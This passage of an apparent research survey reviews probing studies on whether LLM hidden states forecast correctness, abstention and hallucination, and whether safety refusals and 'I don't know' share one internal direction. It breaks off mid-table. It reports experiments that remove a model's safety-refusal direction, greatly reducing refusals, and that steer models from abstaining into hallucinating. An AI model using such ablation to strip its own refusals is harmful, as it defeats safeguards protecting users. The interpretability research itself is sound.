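Questions in some datasets also vary widely in difficulty, which a forecaster can measure without any insight into the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined this with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The task was to judge whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin's main forecasts used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, so they came later than the other forecasts discussed here.

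On the first set of questions, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline some facts about each one, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline reached 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the uncertainty range for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline included zero. The baseline had an unfair advantage because its inputs included which option was correct.

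Kirin also tested the state at the last prompt token, where a forecast could stop a bad answer before the model begins writing it. Adding this state to the question features gave a gain of only 0.026, and the uncertainty range again included zero.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe on the first 48 tokens scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A forecast from the prompt alone cannot distinguish the two answers, because both start from the same hidden states. A word-counting classifier on the same text picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the hidden states were not necessary.

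Finally, results differ between models. On the three sets of mathematics problems that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B was a much better predictor than question length (0.84 versus 0.61). For Qwen2.5 1.5B, a general model of the same size, the probe did worse than length (0.68 versus 0.73). A probe's usefulness on one model is therefore weak evidence of how useful a probe would be on another.

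### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

The claim that models know what they know can mean simply that a model's hidden states predict whether it will answer correctly. A stronger version is that those states contain information about the model's own knowledge that other models' states lack. If a second model's hidden states predict the first model's correctness equally well, the first model's states may reflect only how hard the question is.

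Kadavath and colleagues recognised this problem and compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions it answered correctly, but only by about six percentage points.

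Ji and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they used Mistral 7B's hidden states to predict Llama 2's hallucinations. Accuracy on four types of task was 1.5 to 4 points lower than with Llama 2's own states.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage in having a model predict its own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. However, Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well, and the comparison is weak evidence about which model has better information.

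Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* why such comparisons can miss a real difference. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A perfect forecast for one model would therefore be about 80% accurate for another on the factual questions. A probe can thus predict one model's success from another model's states without any information about the first.

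Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on a model's own states with probes on another model's states. On full test sets, using the model's own states gave no advantage in mathematics, and gave none on facts in two of the three models. They then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models differed. Using the model's own states now gave an advantage of about 5% on facts, across all three models and all three factual datasets, but still none in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew from the early and middle layers onward, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts.

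This test shows that the models have some private information about their factual knowledge, but it probably exaggerates how useful that information is in practice. Another model's states contain information about whether that model will succeed, which usually helps to predict the first model's success too. On the selected questions, that information is misleading, because exactly one of the two models answers each of them correctly. Forecasts were also much less accurate on these questions, whichever model's states they used.

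Lugoloobi and colleagues separated difficulty from self-knowledge in another way, using competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Probes trained on these ratings produced rankings that had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with them, where 1 is a perfect match. Probes trained on the models' own success rates had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64 with those rates. Some of this gap may be noise, since each success rate for one of the models came from just five attempts. Even so, these probes predicted failures better than the students' results did, so the hidden states contained information beyond general difficulty.

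The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim for factual questions and, with suitable training data, for mathematics and code. It supports the stronger claim only for facts, and the effect is small. A model also can't necessarily report the information in its hidden states. *No Answer Needed* found that the stated confidence of several models was near chance. Most of these experiments used small models, and none used the best current ones, so it remains unclear how much information those contain about their own abilities.

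A probe can use both the difficulty of the question and the model's own knowledge, so an operator who wants to catch wrong answers has little reason to care whether the information is private to the model. It matters more whether the probe beats a text classifier on the questions users will ask.

### Low scores and "I don't know"

Predicting that a model would answer incorrectly is different from predicting that it will abstain. *No Answer Needed* offers some evidence that the two are linked, because several of the models it tested occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format and did not mention abstaining.

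Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" tended to have the lowest scores along the trivia direction, below those that the models attempted and got wrong. The paper calls the correlation strong but shows it only in plots for a selection of models and datasets, without a coefficient. The experiment counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when it computed the direction. This partly explains the low scores, but not why these replies scored lower than other wrong answers, which had the same label.

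However, a low score did not determine what the model would do. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B failed, those about Victoria, a German royal, and the wrestler Yokozuna had two of the lowest scores. The model said it didn't know when Victoria was born, but it gave Yokozuna's birth year as 1972 instead of 1966. It also gave the right year for the actor Jim Carter, though that question had one of the lowest scores among those it answered correctly.

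Whether a model abstains depends on both what it knows and how it treats its uncertainty. Suppose two models each have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, a model that maximises plain accuracy should guess, while one that loses 3 points for each error should abstain. The same forecast of success would be correct for both models, even though only the first answers. A change in training or instructions could therefore make a forecast of abstention wrong without changing what the model knows.

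Counting abstentions as errors can also make a correctness forecast look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. A probe gives all the abstentions the lowest scores but scores the other questions at random. Compared with a randomly chosen correct answer, an abstention always scores lower and a wrong answer scores lower half the time. Abstentions make up 60% of the failures, so the AUROC is

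0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

But the probe cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC on the 70 questions the model attempted would be 0.5.

*No Answer Needed* also counts abstentions as failures, which raises its AUROCs by an amount that depends on how often each model abstained. Kadavath and colleagues largely avoided this problem by putting ten worked examples in the prompt, so that the model almost always gave an answer. Their forecasts therefore apply to a model that has to answer, and a chat assistant that is free to decline may behave differently.

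## Whether safety refusals and "I don't know" share one representation

Safety refusals and abstentions often look alike. If a model responds "I'm sorry, I can't provide that phone number", it may be declining for privacy reasons or because it has no record of the person. If both kinds of response depended on one internal signal, an operator could train a probe on whichever kind was easier to label and use it to predict both. Four studies from 2026 tested for a shared signal by computing a direction for each kind and measuring the cosine between the two. The results range from −0.04, practically no overlap, to 0.79.

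### Four studies of the same angle

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found the largest overlap. They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, every question asks how to find a phone number. A model should abstain when the number belongs to a character in a novel, and refuse when it belongs to a named neighbour. The two answerable counterparts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the user's building management office.

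Son and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained further, first to abstain and then to refuse harmful requests. They kept only the question sets in which all six models declined both problem questions, one for abstention and one for refusal, and answered both counterparts. For each kind of declining, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for the counterparts from the mean activation for the declined questions, both at the last prompt token. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and half of the way through each network. It was 0.78 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.72 for Gemma 3 12B, two newer models.

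Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for three kinds of unanswerable question: passages that lack the answer, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. They took the single direction that best fitted all three as the common component and compared it with a safety direction computed from harmful requests and everyday instructions. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.68 for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen3.5 9B in between.

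The two directions also produced different explanations for not answering when Lim and colleagues steered with them. One test question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. With the abstention direction added, Llama responded that there was no record of such a person, while with the safety direction added, it responded that it couldn't provide information on that. But the abstention direction may partly encode a general tendency not to respond, because adding it made the three models abstain on 64 to 90% of conversational openers such as "Hey man, what's up?", which give no reason to abstain.

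Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap in Qwen3 4B. They wrote 64 pairs of prompts for each of the three reasons to decline in Wen and colleagues' survey, using the same template for both prompts in a pair. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, so that a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* became one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*. For ambiguity, they removed a detail such as a film's year or substituted an ambiguous name. For safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one.

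The cosine was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are small but well above chance, since the cosine between random directions in Qwen3 4B's 2,560-dimensional hidden states has a standard deviation of 1/√2560, or about 0.02.

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared the safety-refusal and abstention directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.05 and never exceeded 0.18. At the layers where the safety direction was strongest, the similarity was −0.04 in Qwen3 8B and 0.12 in Gemma 2 9B. Aaliyan also removed each direction to see whether the other behaviour changed. Removing Llama's safety direction greatly reduced its safety refusals, but its abstention rate only went from 82% to 88%, which could be due to chance. Removing the abstention direction had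 only weak effects, so the reverse test is less informative. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours do not share a dominant direction.

| Study | Abstention contrast | Safety contrast | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Nonexistent or unverifiable target, answerable target | Sensitive target, harmless target | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three datasets of unanswerable and answerable questions, combined | Harmful requests, everyday instructions | 0.25 to 0.68 |
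| Itai and colleagues | Invented name, real name | Harmful action, harmless action | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge, answerable questions | Harmful requests, harmless requests | −0.04 to 0.18 |

### The geometry of a shared component

Some other figures in these studies are the cosines in another form, so they are not further evidence of overlap. For example, Son and colleagues split each direction into a part along a common direction and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the common direction had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where the maximum is 1, which they took to show that most of each direction was shared.

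Their common direction is the bisector of the two original directions. Let *a* and *b* be vectors of length 1 with cosine *c*. Their sum has squared length

||*a* + *b*||² = 1 + 1 + 2*c* = 2(1 + *c*)

The bisector *u* is the sum divided by its length, so the part of *a* that lies along *u* has length

*a*·*u* = (1 + *c*) / √(2(1 + *c*)) = √((1 + *c*)/2)

The result for *b* is the same. Cosines of 0.70 and 0.79 give 0.92 and 0.95, exactly the range that Son and colleagues report. Two perpendicular directions would still give 0.71, and Itai and colleagues' cosine of 0.19 would give 0.77 even though the overlap is small.

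Similar arithmetic applies to Lim and colleagues' combined direction. They report that it accounts for 55 to 67% of the total squared length of the three directions it combines. Suppose three vectors of length 1 all have the same non-negative cosine *c* with one another. Their sum has squared length 3 + 6*c*, and each vector's projection onto it has length

(1 + 2*c*) / √(3 + 6*c*) = √((1 + 2*c*)/3)

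Squaring this gives the share that lies along the combined direction:

share = (1 + 2*c*)/3

The minimum share is one third, when the vectors are perpendicular, so 55% should be compared with 33%, not 0. Shares of 55% and 67% correspond to average cosines of about 0.33 and 0.5, well within the range of pairwise cosines that Lim and colleagues found. The better evidence for a common component is that steering with it made the models abstain on 88 to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered, even though it was computed without trivia questions.

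Combining directions also raises their cosine with anything they share, because their differences partly cancel. If the three directions have an average cosine of *s* with the safety direction and *c* with each other, the combined direction has a cosine of *s* / √((1 + 2*c*)/3) with the safety direction. When (1 + 2*c*)/3 is 55 to 67%, this is 1.2 to 1.3 times *s*. The two studies of Llama 3.1 8B therefore disagree less than their headline numbers do, since Lim and colleagues' 0.25 corresponds to an average of about 0.2 for the separate datasets, close to Aaliyan's maximum of 0.18.

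### Why the cosines differ

The choice of model explains some of the spread, since Lim and colleagues' procedure gave very different results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. But three of the studies measured the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and Son and colleagues got 0.71, Lim and colleagues 0.30 and Aaliyan 0.12. Most of that gap must come from differences in how they measured it.

The choice of layer also affects the cosine. Son and colleagues report the highest cosine found at any layer, which favours a large value. Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where steering with it worked best, so their 0.19 compares a knowledge direction from layer 19 with a safety direction from layer 17. This may lower the cosine, because each layer changes the hidden states. However, Aaliyan searched every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found no cosine above 0.18, so choosing the layer with the highest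 cosine does not by itself produce a value of 0.7.

Training has had only small effects in the studies that isolated it. Son and colleagues' extra training lowered the peak cosine by 0.01 to 0.05. Lim and colleagues found cosines of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.32 in three chat models that different developers trained from the same base model.

The remaining gap is most likely due to the choice of prompts. A difference in means captures everything that changes between two groups of prompts, including whatever replaces the part that made the model decline. Son and colleagues used a language model to write the answerable counterparts, and for both kinds of question they told it to prefer public institutions and the user's own records. In the phone number example, both contrasts therefore replace a named individual with an organisation, so each direction may partly encode "not an organisation", which is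 unrelated to declining.

This could produce a substantial cosine on its own. Let *k* be the vector that an unknown target adds to the hidden state, *s* the vector that a sensitive target adds, and *i* the vector that an institution adds. Suppose all three have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that unknown and sensitive targets have nothing in common. The two directions are then *k* − *i* and *s* − *i*, each with length √2, and their cosine is

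(*k* − *i*)·(*s* − *i*) / (√2 × √2) = *i*·*i* / 2 = 0.5

The whole overlap comes from the replacement. Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 is above this value, but their unknown and sensitive targets may also resemble each other, for instance because both are named people. Joad and colleagues found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories of refusal. They compared nearly all their categories with the same pool of harmless prompts, so by the same calculation, values around 0.5 could arise even if the categories had little in common.

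Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explained their result. They found that the hidden states of the two kinds of declined question were less similar to each other than those of the two kinds of counterpart, and concluded that templates were not responsible. But subtracting one mean from the other cancels any wording that a declined question shares with its counterpart. The replacement remains after the subtraction, and the check does not address it.

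However, their directions must encode more than the replacement, because adding either direction made models decline questions they had previously answered. The effect was strong in the further-trained Llama and weak in the further-trained Gemma.

The other studies' prompts have less in common. Itai and colleagues change a name in a factual question to make their knowledge pairs, and an action in an instruction to make their safety pairs. Lim and colleagues derive their safety direction by comparing two unrelated datasets, so it may also encode the datasets' differences in topic and style.

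Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, measured the contribution of topic and format more directly. They paired mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, with answerable versions. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the cosine between the direction for impossible questions and the safety direction averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. When Du and Hu removed the 100 directions along which the answerable questions varied most, which mainly reflect topic and format, the average cosine fell to about 0.1. It was similarly low in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

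The studies also differ in whether the model actually declined. Son et al. kept only questions that every model declined, so their directions could capture the decision itself. Lim et al. and Itai et al. grouped prompts by whether the model should decline. If a model abstains on 30% of the unanswerable questions, the average difference between the groups contains only 30% of whatever changes when it decides to abstain. The rest reflects properties of the questions. The cosines in these two studies may therefore mostly compare unanswerability with harmfulness, which could differ even if both led to the same decision.

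To isolate the behaviour, Du and Hu compared impossible questions where the model noticed the problem with those it answered anyway. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the safety direction. However, the models almost never refused outright, even when they noticed the problem, and pointing out that a calculation is impossible may involve a different process from saying "I don't know". To find out how much of the overlap Son and colleagues found comes from declining, a study would need to select prompts by the model's behaviour, as they did, but use unrelated replacements for the two kinds of question.

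### Why transfer works better one way

Son and colleagues also trained probes to separate one kind of declined question from its counterparts, then tested them on the other kind. The accuracies across the six models were as follows (chance is 50%).

| Probe trained on | Tested on abstentions | Tested on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 95 to 96% | 58 to 63% |
| Safety refusals | 80 to 86% | 82 to 86% |

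A probe trained on safety refusals detects safety refusals and abstentions about equally well, but one trained on abstentions is only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals. The same pattern appeared in the two newer models, in models trained in the opposite order, and on a second set of 125 matched examples. The cosine cannot explain this difference because it is the same whichever kind is compared to the other. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on a shared component, while abstentions also have a strong signal of their own.

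Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two features, A and B, which vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Safety refusals and abstentions both raise A by 2 on average, but abstentions also raise B by 2.6, perhaps because B responds to unfamiliar names. The cosine between the two shifts is then 2/√(2² + 2.6²), or 0.61.

The best linear probe for safety refusals uses only A. It is 84% accurate on safety refusals and on abstentions, since both raise A by the same amount. The best probe for abstentions uses both features and gives B more weight. It is 95% accurate on abstentions but only 64% on safety refusals. These figures are close to Son and colleagues' results, although other arrangements could produce similar ones.

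In this example, the abstention probe misses two-thirds of the safety refusals, mostly because of its cut-off. Safety refusals score higher than answered questions, but because B doesn't rise, few of them reach a cut-off that suits abstentions. Moving the cut-off would raise the accuracy from 64% to 73%. Some of the asymmetry that Son and colleagues found may also come from the cut-off, as happened when Lavi and colleagues moved their directions between datasets. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would help show how much of the asymmetry does.

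### When the two kinds separate

According to Son and colleagues, a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. To find where the reasons separate, they took the part of the final layer's abstention direction that was perpendicular to the bisector and measured how far each kind of declined question shifted along it at every layer. Both shifts stayed near zero for most of the network. In the last few layers, the shift became positive for abstentions and negative for safety refusals.

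Part of this result follows from the method. The bisector lies halfway between the two directions, so removing it leaves remainders that are exact opposites, and the shifts at the final layer had to have opposite signs. Son and colleagues also didn't correct for the length of the shifts, which varies between layers, so longer shifts in late layers would make the separation look sharper. They repeated the analysis with directions from other layers and again found most of the separation late in the network, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length.

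The words linked to these directions are more informative. In the further-trained Llama, the shared direction in the final layer raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the abstention and safety directions separated "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". But the model chooses its opening words in the final layer at the last prompt token, so a split there could reflect how the model phrases its response, even if the reason for declining was settled earlier.

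Another of their results complicates the two-stage account. A probe trained to tell abstentions from safety refusals scored only about 0.11 higher in AUROC than one trained on shuffled labels, with similar results at all layers. If the reason for declining became much clearer in the last few layers, a probe there should have done considerably better.

### One detector or two

The cosine between the refusal and abstention directions matters most to an operator who wants to train a detector on one kind of declining and use it on the other. Suppose abstentions differ from answered questions by 3 standard deviations along the abstention direction, and hidden states vary equally in all directions. If a detector scores prompts along a direction whose cosine with the abstention direction is *c*, the mean scores of the two groups differ by only 3*c* standard deviations. If the scores are normally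 distributed, the detector's AUROC on abstentions is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of 3*c*/√2.

| Cosine between the directions | AUROC of a safety detector on abstentions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 |

A safety detector would rank abstentions nearly as well as a dedicated detector if Son and colleagues' cosines held, but little better than guessing if Aaliyan's average for Llama did. Real users' harmful requests and unanswerable questions are unlikely to match each other as closely as Son and colleagues' questions do, so the lower cosines are probably a safer guide to how a detector trained on only one kind would perform.

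Training one detector on both kinds of declining avoids much of this problem, and it does not require a shared representation. Suppose the two kinds shift hidden states by 3 standard deviations in perpendicular directions. Along the direction halfway between them, each kind produces a shift of 3/√2, or about 2.1. A detector using that direction would have an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a separate detector for each kind. Son and colleagues trained a similar probe on both kinds and found that its AUROC was about 0.45 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. They treat this as support for a dominant shared component, but two unrelated signals could produce nearly the same score.

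A combined detector can predict that a model will decline without identifying the reason. The reason often matters because a search tool may help with a missing fact but should not be used to help with a harmful request. An operator who needs the reason could train a classifier with three outcomes (answer, abstention and safety refusal) and check its errors for each. Son and colleagues' weak result suggests that the hardest requests to classify would be closely matched ones, such as a request for an unknown person's phone number and a request for a private person's. Tests with ordinary prompts could miss this weakness because harmful requests and unanswerable questions usually differ in topic and wording.

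Separate detectors for abstention and safety refusal also need to be tested together whenever a developer changes how readily a model abstains. Lim and colleagues found that steering models to abstain less also weakened their safety refusals, so the two behaviours are linked even though their directions differ. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that the model components contributing to hallucination overlap with those contributing to refusal.

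However, training a model to abstain more need not weaken its refusals. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes using a single example to train Qwen3 4B to abstain. The model refused 93.8% of harmful requests before training and 98.4% afterwards. The weight changes that would promote abstention and those that would promote safety refusal had a cosine similarity of −0.03. But the similarity between the changes for abstention and for logical deduction was also close to zero (0.05), so values this low may be common for any two tasks, and they don't guarantee that changing one behaviour will leave the other alone.

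## Whether abstention and hallucination share internal causes

A model that lacks a fact can abstain or make up an answer, so abstention and hallucination often start from the same gap in knowledge and diverge later. How well a predictor can tell them apart depends on where they diverge and on whether each produces a distinct pattern in the hidden states before the model generates its first word.

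### Shared causes and shared markers

An *upstream cause* is something early in the computation that affects both abstention and hallucination, so changing it would change how often each occurs. A *marker* is a signal that accompanies a behaviour, regardless of what produced it. Abstention and hallucination can share a cause, such as an unfamiliar name, and still have different markers.

Suppose a model lacks the fact for a share *q* of questions and declines a share *d* of those. Ignoring lucky guesses,

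abstentions = *qd*

hallucinations = *q*(1 − *d*)

Suppose a model lacks the knowledge to answer a share *q* of questions, and abstains on a share *d* of those and hallucinates on the rest. If *q* is 40% and *d* is 25%, it abstains on 10% of all questions and hallucinates on 30%. Harder questions that raise *q* to 60% increase both rates, to 15% and 45%. If *q* stays at 40% and training raises *d* to 75%, abstentions rise to 30% and hallucinations fall to 10%. A probe that detects missing knowledge can therefore predict that the model will either abstain or hallucinate, but not which.

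### A default to decline

The best-known account of this choice comes from studies of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. As Kazei summarises it, both models abstain by default, and recognising a name suppresses the default. In Haiku, the process has four steps:

1. The chat format activates features that promote an "I can't answer" response, whatever the question is.
2. A name in the question activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
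3. If the model recognises the name, features for known entities suppress both groups.
4. With declining suppressed, features related to the topic determine the answer.

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and replies that it has no record of such a sports figure.

On this account, a hallucination occurs when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they kept Haiku from declining. Inhibiting them strongly enough made it decline.

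Other interventions mostly fit this account. Strengthening the features for known answers made Haiku say that Batkin plays a seemingly random sport. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The evidence covers only a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so these four steps are probably only part of the mechanism.

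Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested recognition on many more names. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. Using sparse autoencoders, they then gave each feature a score based on how often it was active at the last token of a name:

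*s* = (share of known names) − (share of unknown names)

A feature with a score near 1 detects known names, and one near −1 detects unknown names. The features that worked best across all four types of name were in the middle layers. One was active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues used these features to steer models on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstentions. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors added to steer the models were also about twice as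 long as the hidden state, well outside anything a normal prompt would produce.

The unknown-name feature also affects how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, some *attention heads*, components that move information between token positions, carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. The same signal can thus make the model more likely to abstain and less able to retrieve the fact. Recognition is therefore a good candidate for an upstream cause of both abstention and hallucination.

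The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat or abstain. Ferrando and colleagues take the features' effect on the chat model as evidence that later training built abstention on an existing mechanism for recognising names.

### Familiar names without the fact

If recognizing a name can stop a model from declining to answer without supplying the fact, hallucinations about familiar names should look like correct answers internally. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with 12,293 factual prompts. For example, a model might hallucinate by completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which it strongly associates with Obama, instead of "Honolulu".

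To separate such errors from others, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predicted answer changed. They called a wrong answer an *associated hallucination* if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. For comparison, they also used the probability that the model gave its answer. The AUROCs were:

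| Signal | Model | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe | Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Answer probability | Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Both signals detect an answer that has little connection to the subject's name. The answer's probability is useless for detecting associated hallucinations, and the probe detects them only moderately well. These hallucinations made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, but 29% on the most popular. A forecaster tested mainly on obscure subjects could therefore look much better than it would on popular ones.

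Cheang and colleagues classed hallucinations as associated if they depended on the name, which explains some of their similarity to correct answers. But they also disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last prompt token, neither of which they had used to select the errors. Correct answers and associated hallucinations again responded similarly, while unassociated hallucinations changed less.

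The resemblance is incomplete, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature at the end of the prompt that predicted errors on the questions Gemma 2B attempted, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Hidden states can therefore contain some sign of doubt even when the model answers.

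### A model that answers by default

Kazei's study of three small models suggests that not every model declines by default. It uses 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts, and 488 concern events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure questions, the old questions would all be easy and the new ones impossible, so a probe could predict errors from the date alone.

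Qwen3 1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and abstained on 147. It abstained only on questions about later events, and got 156 of the 296 questions about earlier facts wrong. In the notation above, *d* was 0 for earlier facts and 37% for later events. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not get right.

Kazei's probes distinguished upcoming abstentions from hallucinations better than text-based classifiers did, though only slightly for Llama. The Qwen probe led by 9.6 percentage points even on the questions about later events alone, so it was not just detecting dates. Llama's hidden states may still carry the signal, since a probe for its abstentions beat the text classifiers by 18 points on the PopQA question set and 25 on TriviaQA.

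Kazei then used the probe's direction to steer Qwen at the last prompt token, just before the model computes its first word. There were 30 questions in each group:

- **Questions it had got wrong.** A push towards abstaining, slightly shorter than the hidden state itself, made 97% of responses open with typical abstaining words, usually "As". Doubling the push raised this to 100%. At both strengths, only 30% of the full responses were abstentions.
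- **Questions it had declined.** The strongest push away from abstaining turned 77% of the responses into wrong answers, and 17% remained abstentions. At most two of the 30 became correct answers.
- **Questions it had got right.** The same push away from abstaining left 93% of answers correct. The strongest push towards abstaining made every response open like an abstention, but 53% still gave the right answer.

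The direction therefore controls how the response opens, not what the model knows. The probe may be detecting an opening phrase that Qwen uses when it abstains, which limits what we can conclude from its success.

Steering produced full abstentions more often in Gemma. The rate reached 87% of the questions Gemma had got wrong, but only when the added vector was many times longer than the hidden state. Vectors at most as long as the hidden state produced full abstentions on 30 to 40% of those questions, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. Llama hallucinated on too few questions for a proper test.

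Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse features in Qwen for markers of each behaviour. One feature was active on every abstention and on 49% of wrong answers. Strengthening this feature alone made an abstaining word the most likely first token on all 30 wrong answers tested. The search found no comparable feature for hallucinations. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, the phrasing or the format of an attempted answer.

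Kazei concludes from this that Qwen answers by default, that abstaining needs a special signal, and that a hallucination is an ordinary attempt at an answer with the fact missing. The failed search only weakly supports that conclusion, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states and Kazei searched only one layer. The account of Haiku also predicts no special feature for hallucination, since in that account a hallucination is just an answer that the model failed to suppress.

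The models' behavior is better evidence that their defaults differ. On PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying popularity, Llama abstained on 62.9% of questions and Qwen on 1.7%. Training is a plausible reason for the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and Gemma 2's developers also included examples of abstaining. Kazei found no such training described in Qwen3's technical report.

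These results come from one author and from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Qwen3 1.7B also graded the responses, including its own, although its labels agreed substantially with those of a stronger model that could search the web. The main limitation is that Qwen abstained only on questions about later events, and nearly always mentioned its knowledge cutoff when it did. The signal that Kazei found may therefore indicate only that kind of abstention, and not, for example, abstention on a question about an invented person.

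### Four cases

Crossing what the model knows with what it does gives four cases:

| Case | Does it have the fact? | Does it recognise the name? | Is there a signal to decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | Weak or absent |
| Over-abstention | Yes | Perhaps too weakly | Strong |
| Hallucination | No | Sometimes | Weak or absent |
| Abstention | No | Usually not | Strong |

Abstentions and hallucinations both occur when the model lacks the relevant fact, which is why Qwen's abstentions turned into wrong answers when Kazei steered against them. The model does have the fact when it answers correctly or over-abstains, which is why Qwen still gave about half of its correct answers when its response opened with an abstention.

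Abstentions and over-abstentions share the signal to decline. The unknown-name feature can produce either one: an abstention if the model doesn't know the answer, or an over-abstention if it does. That signal is weak in both correct answers and hallucinations, which also share much of the process of recalling facts when the name is familiar.

No single signal in the table identifies hallucinations. To predict a hallucination, a probe has to distinguish it from an abstention, using the signal to decline, and from a correct answer, using any evidence in the hidden state that the model lacks the fact. Distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers is harder when the name is familiar.

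Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions far better than its abstentions do. On SelfAware, the set of answerable and unanswerable questions described earlier, a linear probe on the hidden states separates the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. The next table gives the average position of each group along the direction from unanswerable to answerable.

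| | Model answered | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
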